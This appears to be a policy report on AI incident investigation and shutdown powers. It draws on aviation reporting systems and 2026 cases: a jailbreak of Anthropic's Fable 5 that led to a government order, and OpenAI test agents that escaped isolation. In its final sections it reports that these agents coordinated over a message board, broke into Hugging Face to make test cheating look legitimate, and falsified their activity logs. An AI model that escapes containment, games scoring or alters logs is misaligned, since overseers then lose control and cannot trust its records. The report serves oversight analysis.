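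In this example, an enforcer that defends its stops looks better for the public than an unbiased one, because the developer must offer a stricter test to persuade it. That holds only if a strict enough test exists. Suppose the best available test gives the right answer 90 percent of the time for safe and dangerous systems alike. A pass would lower the probability of danger from 0.9 to 0.5. That would be just enough to satisfy an unbiased enforcer, but one defending its stop would refuse to lift it, and every safe system would stay off.

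Overcaution can hide defensive bias by offsetting it. If officials expect so much blame for a missed danger that they count it as 20 instead of 10, an enforcer with no past decision to defend will stop a system when p is above one third. An agency that would have to reverse its own clearance also counts 5 for embarrassment, which raises the threshold back to 0.5. It then acts exactly as an unbiased agency would, until either pressure changes.

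### Tampering and uncertainty about the bar

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes the assumption, made so far, that the developer reports its results honestly. In its model, the persuader sometimes writes the official report, and the reader cannot tell when this has happened. We can apply this idea to the worked example to find how much tampering each enforcer would tolerate. Suppose a truthful test would pass only the 10 safe systems, but the developer can turn some fraction of all results into passes. An unbiased enforcer should stop trusting a pass once that fraction exceeds one in nine, because more than 10 dangerous systems would then pass. An enforcer defending its clearance would keep accepting passes until the fraction exceeded one in three.

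The developer also needs to know the enforcer's bar. Robertson studied a version of the courtroom example in which the judge dislikes losses more than she values equal gains, and found that persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates her aversion to losses. In the worked example, a test designed for a bar of 0.5 would fail completely against an enforcer with a bar of 0.25. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who does not know how common guilt is, facing an experienced judge who does.

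An enforcer could exploit this uncertainty by running its own checks after the developer's test. The developer's ideal result leaves the enforcer exactly undecided, and Kamenica and Gentzkow noted that even a little extra information would help a judge in that position. A developer that expected such checks might have to offer stronger evidence from the start.

### When an independent finding is not enough

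Full evidence removed the effect of both biases in the worked example, which is a good reason to take the design of tests away from the developer. But investigators rarely have full evidence. Suppose half of systems are dangerous and an independent investigator is right 70 percent of the time. Out of 100 systems, the investigator correctly reports danger in 35 of the 50 dangerous ones and wrongly reports it in 15 of the 50 safe ones. Of its 50 reports of danger, 35 are correct, so a system reported as dangerous has a 0.7 probability of being dangerous.

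An unbiased enforcer would stop the system, but one whose shutdown threshold is 0.75 because it granted the clearance would leave it running. The investigation then makes no difference, even though the investigator is independent and the enforcer has understood the report correctly. The FAA faced the same conflict of interest over the 737 MAX.

The same thing can happen after a stop. If the investigator reports that the system is safe, the probability of danger falls to 0.3. An unbiased enforcer would let the system restart, but one defending its own stop would wait until the probability fell below 0.25.

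A second investigator could help. If two investigators, each right 70 percent of the time, independently report danger, the probability of danger rises to about 0.84, which is enough for even the enforcer defending its earlier clearance to act. Two teams that read the same incomplete logs would not be independent, so their agreement would be weaker evidence. A legislature could also give another agency the power to grant clearances, or require a shutdown once a fixed trigger is met, as US bank law does.

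Requiring two bodies to agree before a stop would miss more dangerous systems than letting one body decide. In *Multiregulation and Development*, Laffont discusses how to arrange two decision makers when each can accept something bad or reject something good. Suppose each body judges systems independently and is right 70 percent of the time. If both must agree before a stop, they will miss 51 percent of dangerous systems and needlessly stop 9 percent of safe ones. If either can order a stop alone, they will miss 9 percent of dangerous systems and needlessly stop 51 percent of safe ones. A single body would miss 30 percent of dangerous systems and needlessly stop 30 percent of safe ones. Separating investigation from enforcement does not have to mean requiring agreement, since the enforcer can act on its own quick check.

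### What the models leave out

In the worked example, everyone knows how likely danger is and how large a loss each mistake would cause. For a new AI system, nobody may know whether the probability of danger is 0.9 or 0.3, and a developer and an enforcer might disagree about it in good faith. The losses may also be unequal. If a wrong continuation would cause a loss of 100 and a wrong stop a loss of only 10, an unbiased enforcer would stop the system at any probability above about 0.09.

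The example also treats embarrassment as the only effect of reversing a decision, but an agency that quickly corrects its own mistake might earn respect instead. If that respect were worth 5 to the agency, its threshold for stopping a system it had cleared would fall to 0.25, and it would stop such systems too often.

In the example, bias affects only the enforcer's decision. A combined body might also avoid looking for evidence against itself, as the narrow scope of MSHA's accident report on Crandall Canyon suggests. It might then never produce the 70 percent finding, so an independent investigator would be worth more than the example implies.

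The models also leave out delay, apart from the time advocates lose by taking turns. In the example, evidence arrives immediately and the enforcer decides only once. Suppose instead that the harm of 10 from a dangerous system builds up evenly over twenty days. If a separate investigator takes ten days to pass on its finding, half the harm has occurred before the enforcer reads it. An enforcer that can order a temporary stop while it waits would avoid this harm, but it would also stop some safe systems for ten days.

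Finally, the models do not account for the shortage of engineers to staff a second agency. Few people can reconstruct how an AI agent escaped from a test, and splitting them between two bodies could make both less accurate. If a system is initially as likely to be dangerous as safe, and a combined team is right 80 percent of the time, its report of danger would raise the probability of danger to 80 percent. That exceeds the 75 percent the biased enforcer requires before shutting a system down. If separation reduced the investigators' accuracy to 70 percent, the same enforcer would leave the system running.

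## What does an investigator gain and lose by having no power to punish or stop?

An investigator with no power to punish can learn about mistakes that people would hide from an enforcer, but it has to rely on other agencies to act on its findings, and they may act slowly or refuse. The best evidence of the gain comes from a confidential reporting system that NASA has run for aviation since 1976. However, an enforcer can also obtain candid reports if people believe its promise not to punish them, so the need for candour does not by itself justify separating investigation from enforcement.

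### Why pilots would report to NASA but not to the FAA

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. In the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *Secret is safe*, Linda Connell, who later directed NASA's reporting system, recalls that United also raised the problem with the FAA, which "didn't know what to do with the information".

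The FAA opened its own reporting programme in spring 1975 and offered to waive disciplinary action against people who reported. According to Connell, the programme received no reports in the first six months.

Pilots had some reason to distrust the FAA. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, describes an earlier FAA scheme, from 1968 to 1971, for reporting near misses between aircraft. The FAA withdrew its promise of immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply, and the agency abandoned the scheme. Participants also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out some of the data. When the FAA tried again in 1975, the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, told the agency that it could not receive the reports itself.

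The FAA therefore asked NASA to run the scheme. NASA did aviation research but had no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976, and the FAA paid most of the cost.

Someone who files a paper report with the ASRS writes their name on a detachable strip. NASA's staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. Under the original procedure, they sent such reports to the Justice Department or the NTSB with the name attached. With any other report, an analyst may call the reporter for more detail. The staff then return the strip as proof of filing, remove anything else that could identify the reporter, and destroy the original. The FAA is not allowed to ask NASA who was involved.

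NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so it sends a warning to whoever can. In one early case, a controller cleared a pilot flying at night near Las Vegas to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot had to ask at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report from another pilot, and it alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures. Neither pilot had crashed, so the NTSB had no accident to investigate.

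### What the number of reports can prove

The ASRS received 1,464 reports in its first three months, according to Billings, the NASA doctor who managed it. By 1979 it was receiving more than 5,000 a year, although its designers had expected 2,000. Eisenbraun writes that reports increased about tenfold when NASA took over. That would mean the FAA had received some reports, which is hard to reconcile with Connell's account that it received none, but a few may have come in after the first six months. In both accounts, far more people reported to NASA than to the FAA.

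The FAA had offered a waiver before NASA took over, so the waiver alone had evidently failed to win pilots' trust. But the FAA also made some concessions, such as keeping the names of airlines out of the database, and organisations representing pilots and controllers then agreed to recommend the new system to their members. We therefore can't tell how much of the increase came from NASA's independence.

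The near-miss scheme is a rough test of the waiver's effect, because the FAA received the reports throughout and they dwindled after it withdrew immunity. Neither comparison had a control group, but together they suggest that pilots wanted both a recipient they trusted and a promise of no punishment.

Later totals are harder to interpret. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 106,087 reports in 2023, and by April 2026 the total since 1976 had passed 2.3 million. NASA described the 2023 surge as a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. The recovery of air travel after the pandemic could also explain it. NASA's *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* cautions that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of events, so reports of a hazard can double without the hazard becoming more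 common. NASA also accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, told Congress that the agency's regional directors unanimously thought the ASRS had provided no significant information they did not already have. But the FAA was not neutral, since a NASA study had recently contradicted its projections of near mid-air collisions. There was also evidence that the reports were useful. In its first three months the ASRS issued 130 warnings, and the FAA and others were acting on 70 of them when Billings wrote his account.

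### Safe harbour and its exclusions

Under the original safe harbour, one report protected everyone involved in an incident from FAA discipline, including people who had not filed it. In 1979 Bond proposed to end the safe harbour while keeping reporters' names secret. He said the safe harbour had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. He also complained that one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have broken a rule.

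Representative John Burton, who chaired the subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, argued that Bond had exaggerated the damage. He found that in 28 percent of the blocked cases, the FAA had not asked NASA about a report within the 45 days allowed. He found deficiencies in the FAA's equipment or procedures in another 40 percent. Punishing the pilots in those cases might have done little to prevent a repeat.

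Bond and the system's advisers agreed on a narrower waiver, which protects only the person who files the report. Under the current version, the FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days of committing or discovering it, and the FAA had not found another violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and conduct that reveals a lack of competence. The number of reports still grew enormously after 1979, so reporting apparently did not depend on immunity for everyone involved.

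Excluding accidents leaves pilots with the least protection when their mistakes cause the most harm. A promise that covered accidents would be hard to defend to the public, and the NTSB investigates accidents anyway. The system is therefore most useful for near misses, which often leave no wreckage and may have no other witnesses.

The waiver has never required anyone to tolerate a hazard. In 1979, for example, a major airport resurfaced a dangerously slick runway after a warning from NASA, without needing to know which pilot had complained.

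An enforcer can also receive candid reports directly. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, airline employees report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to a partnership between the airline and the FAA that usually includes a union. In guidance quoted in Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, the FAA promises to resolve these problems through corrective action instead of punishment. FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* lists 262 operators with 767 such programmes. The FAA has kept its enforcement powers but agreed to limit their use. A combined AI body could try the same approach, although a new agency would have no record of keeping its promises.

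### What an AI developer would risk by being candid

The ASRS waiver protects individual pilots from fines and temporary suspensions. A frontier developer would have more to lose from a candid incident report, because it might describe which safeguards failed and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer warns that such a report could be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

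Anonymity would also be less effective than it is in aviation. Many pilots fly into Las Vegas, so a report about its air traffic control may not reveal who wrote it. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a useful description of an incident would often identify the developer.

In the water-utility case, an AI version of the ASRS might protect the developer if a monitor had caught the agent at the open gateway. Once the agent had used someone else's password and copied the utility's records, prosecutors might suspect a computer crime. If the safe harbour excluded crimes, the developer's lawyers would probably advise it to say as little as possible, even though investigators could learn more from the break-in than from the near miss.

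Existing AI schemes offer limited protection. More than 120 organisations back SAFE, a proposed incident-reporting framework for AI agents. It lists nine kinds of evidence that companies should preserve, including prompts and records of the tools an agent used. TinyFish (2026) found that the August draft had no safe harbour. Companies would report to the alliance behind the scheme instead of an independent recipient, and the alliance had not yet carried out its plan to remove identifying details.

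In October 2026, the US government issued voluntary guidance inviting developers to share incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. NIST, like NASA, does not regulate the companies that would report to it. But Hoefer notes that a White House task force also told developers that month to disclose incidents immediately. A developer might hesitate to write candidly to one part of the government if another part could order its model offline.

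Legislators could require reports instead of relying on goodwill. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public. They found that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents. A mandatory report might still be short and guarded, because a law can more easily require a company to disclose an incident than to be frank about it.

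Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). They found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because people are less willing to report voluntarily to a regulator that might fine them. They suggest governments may need a separate system for each goal.

A safe harbour can make mandatory reporting easier to enforce. Suppose, using invented figures, that reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in fines and damages, and that outsiders would discover a hidden incident one time in ten. If they did, the developer would pay the same $20 million plus a penalty for hiding it. The penalty would have to exceed $180 million to make reporting cheaper than hiding. If a safe harbour cut the cost of reporting to $5 million, a penalty above $30 million would be enough. An investigator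 with no enforcement powers could not impose the penalty, so another agency would have to.

### Recommendations that others can refuse

According to NTSB's *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report*, the board has issued more than 15,600 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82 percent of them as "acceptable". Another 1,143 were still open in September 2025. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* lists 67 closed as acceptable in 2025 and 9 closed as unacceptable. Closing a recommendation usually takes several years. In April 2026, for example, the board closed three recommendations prompted by a seaplane crash that killed ten people in September 2022. It closed them after the seaplane's manufacturer improved its maintenance instructions.

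The 82 percent figure does not measure how often the NTSB changes an unwilling agency's mind. The board itself decides which responses are acceptable, and it counts a revised manual the same as a new national rule. Some recipients might have made the changes anyway. An average can also hide one agency's poor record. According to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), a journalism centre found that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations.

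The CSB has had similar trouble getting major rules adopted. In 2006 it recommended that OSHA write a general standard to prevent combustible dust explosions in factories. Two years later, a sugar dust explosion killed 14 workers at a Georgia refinery. OSHA began work on a rule in 2009 but dropped it from its agenda in 2017.

The NTSB's dispute with the FAA over the January 2025 collision near Washington also concerns a costly national rule. Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses ‘Unacceptable’* that the board rejected 11 of the FAA's 33 responses in September 2026, including one about ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. The law already requires aircraft in some airspace to broadcast their positions, but not to carry ADS-B In. NTSB simulations suggested that ADS-B In could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact and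 the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

The FAA had not told the NTSB whether it would require the equipment, though it had taken other steps, including reviewing helicopter routes in several cities and issuing a directive to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart. The NTSB also appealed to Congress. The Senate passed a safety bill in December 2025 and the House passed a different one in April 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* that the two chambers began their August recess without agreeing on a final version.

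The government responded faster to a narrower request. In March 2025 the NTSB made urgent recommendations about the airspace around the airport, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. An investigator's advice can lead to quick action when the danger is obvious and the remedy affects one place.

Giving the NTSB the power to stop flights would not have settled the argument over ADS-B In. The board could have threatened to ground every aircraft without the equipment, but it would have had to consider the cost. Airlines would also have had a stronger reason to lobby it. At present the board can recommend what it thinks is safest because someone else decides whether the benefit is worth the cost.

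### Slow inquiries, scarce staff and lost evidence

Major NTSB inquiries commonly take one to two years. The board took about 12 months to investigate the collision near Washington and 17 months to investigate the Alaska Airlines panel that blew out in January 2024. It took 20 months to investigate the container ship *Dali*, which hit a bridge in Baltimore in March 2024 and killed six workers. A frontier developer may have replaced its model by the time such an inquiry ends, although the findings could still apply to the new model.

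Investigators in a combined body would also need time to test parts, hold hearings and argue about causes, so separation is not the main reason these inquiries take so long. The NTSB can make recommendations before it finishes an inquiry, and it issued 14 urgent ones in 2025. The delay matters most if an enforcer waits for the final report before acting.

Separation also spreads scarce specialists across two agencies, and the NTSB already has trouble recruiting them. Congress told it to employ 445 people, but it had 416 in September 2025, and about a quarter of them could retire within a year. An AI investigator would have to compete for staff with the companies it investigated.

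Agencies can also damage each other's evidence. In April 2013 an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people. The CSB complained to Congress that criminal investigators had irreversibly altered the site with cranes and bulldozers while searching for the source of the fire. Merging the CSB with OSHA or the EPA would not have prevented this, because the criminal investigators belonged to other agencies. After an AI incident, two agencies could often share copies of the same logs, so they would be more likely to clash over access to the original system, for example if one wanted to question the agent and the other to shut it down.

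Confidentiality can also cause information to be lost. Bond complained that much of the ASRS data was nearly a year old and that the FAA could not verify it without knowing who had supplied it. A combined body could ask the witness further questions, unless it had promised its investigators' sources the same confidentiality.

A combined body would avoid several of these problems in the water-utility case. Its engineers could copy the logs, find that the version on sale had the same fault and order the developer to cut off its network tools that day, without having to persuade another agency that the danger was real. Once they had established the cause, they could require the repair before allowing a restart, instead of making a recommendation the developer could decline. The same team could then check whether the repair worked.

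But a shutdown authority with its own engineers could do most of this without writing the final account of causes. A separate investigator could share its early findings with the authority and recommend conditions for a restart. The authority might reject those conditions, but a law could make that harder by requiring it to publish its reasons before the model runs again.

### Would enforcement powers protect an agency from politicians?

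Since 2025, the US government has closed one investigative body and tried to close another, neither of which could punish anyone. But the President has also removed members of agencies with enforcement powers, so those powers do not guarantee independence.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts within the Department of Homeland Security, began reviewing major cyberattacks in 2022 but had no power to subpoena evidence. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service and criticised the company's security culture. On January 20, 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the board. The members never finished their investigation of Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks. In November 2026 members of Congress were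 still proposing a new board.

The CSB has survived several attempts to abolish it. President Trump's first administration repeatedly proposed ending its funding, and Congress refused. In 2025 his second administration proposed closing it by the end of September 2026, arguing that it duplicated the work of the EPA and OSHA. Congress again funded it for the 2026 financial year.

Neither the Cyber Safety Review Board nor the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) had enforcement powers, but the government could close the Cyber Safety Review Board much more easily. The Department of Homeland Security set it up under a presidential order, so the department could dismiss its members without asking Congress. Congress created the CSB by statute and approves its budget, which gives the CSB some protection, although it still has to defend its existence when a President proposes to close it.

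President Trump removed the NTSB's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, even though board members have legal protection against removal. Brown challenged his removal in court. The board had four members at a meeting in June 2025 and only three, the minimum for a quorum, in 2026. A President who wanted to block an accident report might therefore need only to create one more vacancy.

President Trump removed members of several enforcement agencies in the same period. In May 2025 he dismissed three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which investigates dangerous products and can order recalls. In June he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also combines investigation with enforcement.

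Under the reasoning in two temporary Supreme Court orders from 2025, an agency that can punish or shut down companies has a weaker claim to protection from presidential removal than one that only investigates. In May the Court allowed the President to keep members of two labour agencies out of office while their lawsuits continued. It reasoned that, with narrow exceptions, the President may remove officials who exercise executive power on his behalf. In July it applied the same reasoning to the three product-safety commissioners. In December it heard arguments on the wider question in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission. The NTSB's position is less clear, because it can also issue subpoenas and decide appeals against FAA sanctions.

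Enforcement powers may still make an agency harder to abolish. Airlines and aircraft manufacturers need the FAA's approvals to do business, so they would suffer if it closed. No company needs an accident report in the same way. But an industry that depends on an agency also has more reason to influence it.

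## Who investigated and who stopped the AI systems in the incidents of 2026?

In the main AI incidents of 2026, developers usually investigated their own systems and decided whether to stop them and when to restart them. The main exception was a US Commerce Department order of June 12, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all users.

In a third arrangement, alongside the combined body and the separated model, developers investigate themselves. Like a combined body, a developer holds the evidence and can switch the system off. But it also built the system, hopes to profit from it or its successors, and usually chooses how much of its findings to publish.

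None of these cases proves defensive bias or persuasion. The Commerce Department probably lifted its order because Anthropic added a new safeguard, but the public accounts leave out the test results that would confirm or rule this out. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI openly acknowledged missing several warnings, but the independent inquiry it invited did not cover OpenAI's response.

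### The report behind the June order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way to get past Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

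According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon first told Anthropic about the finding. Then, on June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

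Officials tried for hours the next morning to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable, but failed. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had cut off access for everyone.

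The letter was formally an export control, but it worked as a shutdown order. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised the models would have to go offline, he called Lutnick, who said this was the goal.

Amazon had supplied the first evidence, and what the government had checked for itself is less clear. S&P Global (2026) reported House committee testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. He said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, which tests AI models. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order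 and that the law did not require them to.

Formally, different offices assessed the danger and issued the order, but both belonged to Lutnick's Commerce Department, which therefore acted as a combined body. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. It is unclear from this account whether CAISI had tested the jailbreak before the letter went out, about a day after Jassy's call.

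### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the evening of the order. The company complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer could prevent every jailbreak, so applying this standard to all developers would halt all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

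Many security specialists agreed with Anthropic about the evidence, and about 100 said in an open letter that other models could review code similarly (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later repeated the only exploit demonstration with eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, and all eight could produce the exploit.

These comparisons concern the examples in Amazon's report and are weaker evidence of what else the technique might have unlocked. A gap in the safeguards also matters more when the model is more capable. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The two sides were therefore partly arguing about different questions, since Anthropic focused on what the jailbreak had produced and the government on what it might produce.

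Officials showed no sign of defending an earlier clearance. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Two days earlier, a source close to the company had told Axios only that the government knew of the plan and did not object. Either way, officials reversed that decision three days after the launch, which they would have been slow to do if they had wanted to protect it.

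Overcaution and distrust are more plausible explanations. The administration had already quarrelled with Anthropic over military uses of its models and over access to Mythos for a foreign telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials complained that Anthropic had dismissed Amazon's warning. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the problem.

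Outsiders can also persuade a regulator to stop an AI system. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which gave it a financial reason not to exaggerate the danger. Axios did not name the other companies that called, so readers cannot tell whether any of them stood to gain from Fable's removal.

### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic arrived in Washington within two days, but the first round of talks ended on June 16 with the order still in place. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to prove it had already fixed the issue. CAISI and the NSA judged its fixes inadequate, and the company made more changes.

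The main fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time and passed blocked requests to an older model. It also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos again. He lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on June 30, after the heads of various agencies had approved the changes, and Fable returned to the public on July 1. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on rules for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

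### Did the evidence change, or did Anthropic persuade officials?

The timing suggests that the evidence changed. Anthropic argued on June 12 that the jailbreak was trivial, but officials issued the order, and it was still in force after the talks in Washington the following week. Lutnick lifted it only after government testers had rejected one attempt at a safeguard and Anthropic had built a new one. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the NRC dropped its draft order before anyone had inspected the reactor.

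Other details fit persuasion better, or at least bargaining. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models, dedicated staff and a large amount of computing power for research, none of which made Fable harder to jailbreak. In mid-June, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might simply be a change of attitude by Anthropic. Lutnick allowed the limited return of Mythos first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable. That sequence has an innocent explanation, since restricting a model to vetted organisations is itself a safeguard. Lutnick's letter cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to cooperate, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) said it was unclear how the company had addressed the original concerns.

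Both the government and Anthropic were under pressure. Foreign governments and security experts criticised the order, which gave officials a reason to end it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and would struggle to do so while the government might switch off its models at any time. This pressure may have led the company to concede more than the hazard required.

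The order may also have been a mistake that officials came to recognize. If weaker models could do everything described in Amazon's report, blocking the technique in Fable made little difference to attackers. Accepting that argument, if it was accurate, would not count as persuasion. The new classifier would then have let officials lift the order without admitting an error, which would be a mild form of defensive bias toward a stop. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That fits this explanation, but CAISI could have considered the old safeguards strong and still wanted Anthropic to close the gap.

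The new safeguard therefore looks like the immediate reason for the reversal. It is harder to judge whether the safeguard reduced the danger enough to justify the reversal.

Dated test results would help most. CAISI and the NSA presumably have results for the original safeguards, the rejected fix and the final one. If they set a pass mark in advance and only the final version met it, the evidence changed. If they lowered the mark, or the results barely differed, bargaining or persuasion is a more likely explanation. The same tests on rival models would show whether Fable had ever been unusually dangerous. Written reasons from the agency heads would show how they weighed the tests against Anthropic's promises.

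On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations, the names of those who had prepared them, the results for other models, the criteria for restoring access and the identity of whoever would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published the order, so outsiders could not read it at first.

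### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents were supposed to have no contact with each other or with the open internet. They found ways around both restrictions, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

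Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it on its own systems and announced it on July 16. OpenAI realised on July 20 that its models were responsible, after contacting Hugging Face about exposed passwords and similar credentials it had found in its own investigation. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

Only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source. It began shutting down the tests on July 19, after a security alert. It later locked away the research model and delayed some training of new models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

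OpenAI had already decided once not to stop the tests and once to restart them. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI disclosed that a monitoring tool had raised an alarm on June 27. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call team advised that it did not need to be stopped. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal service that supplied them with software. Investigators found the next day that the service had been under unauthorised control, so OpenAI took it offline and preserved the data. It then closed the known security holes and resumed testing on July 7, and agents reached the internet again on July 8.

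The repair dealt with the flaws the agents had used, but not with their tendency to look for new ones. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not grasp the significance of those exchanges. Separate agencies can lose time by failing to share evidence, and the same thing happened here within a single company that had every power it needed. OpenAI may also have wanted to keep its tests on schedule, but poor communication is enough to explain the restart.

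### Three accounts of the same incident

OpenAI (2026) first acknowledged on July 21, a day after making the connection, that its models had caused the breach and had escaped from what it called a "highly isolated environment". It said its own security team had discovered the unusual activity, and credited Hugging Face with stopping the intrusion on Hugging Face's side. It did not mention the sightings in May, the alarm on June 27 or the shutdown on July 5. A week later it added that agents had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services.

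Leaving out the earlier warnings made OpenAI look better, which is consistent with defensive bias. But the company called its findings preliminary, and it may not yet have connected the events.

The technical report five weeks later was much more candid. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report showed that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. A company determined to protect itself would probably not have published the advice of June 27. Still, OpenAI judged its own conduct mildly, writing that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response, and that it was reviewing its procedures separately.

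The third account came from outside OpenAI. The company invited METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what the agents had done. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day as OpenAI's technical report, which drew on the outside researchers' work.

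### What the outside inquiry added

The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI first said that the models were trying to steal the answers to their test. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers, but wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so they could make their cheating look legitimate. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have removed the motive.

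The agents had learned to falsify parts of their own activity records. METR found false entries, all small and easy to spot, in about 7 percent of the records it studied. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, added that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Even so, future investigators will have to check whether an agent has altered the logs they rely on.

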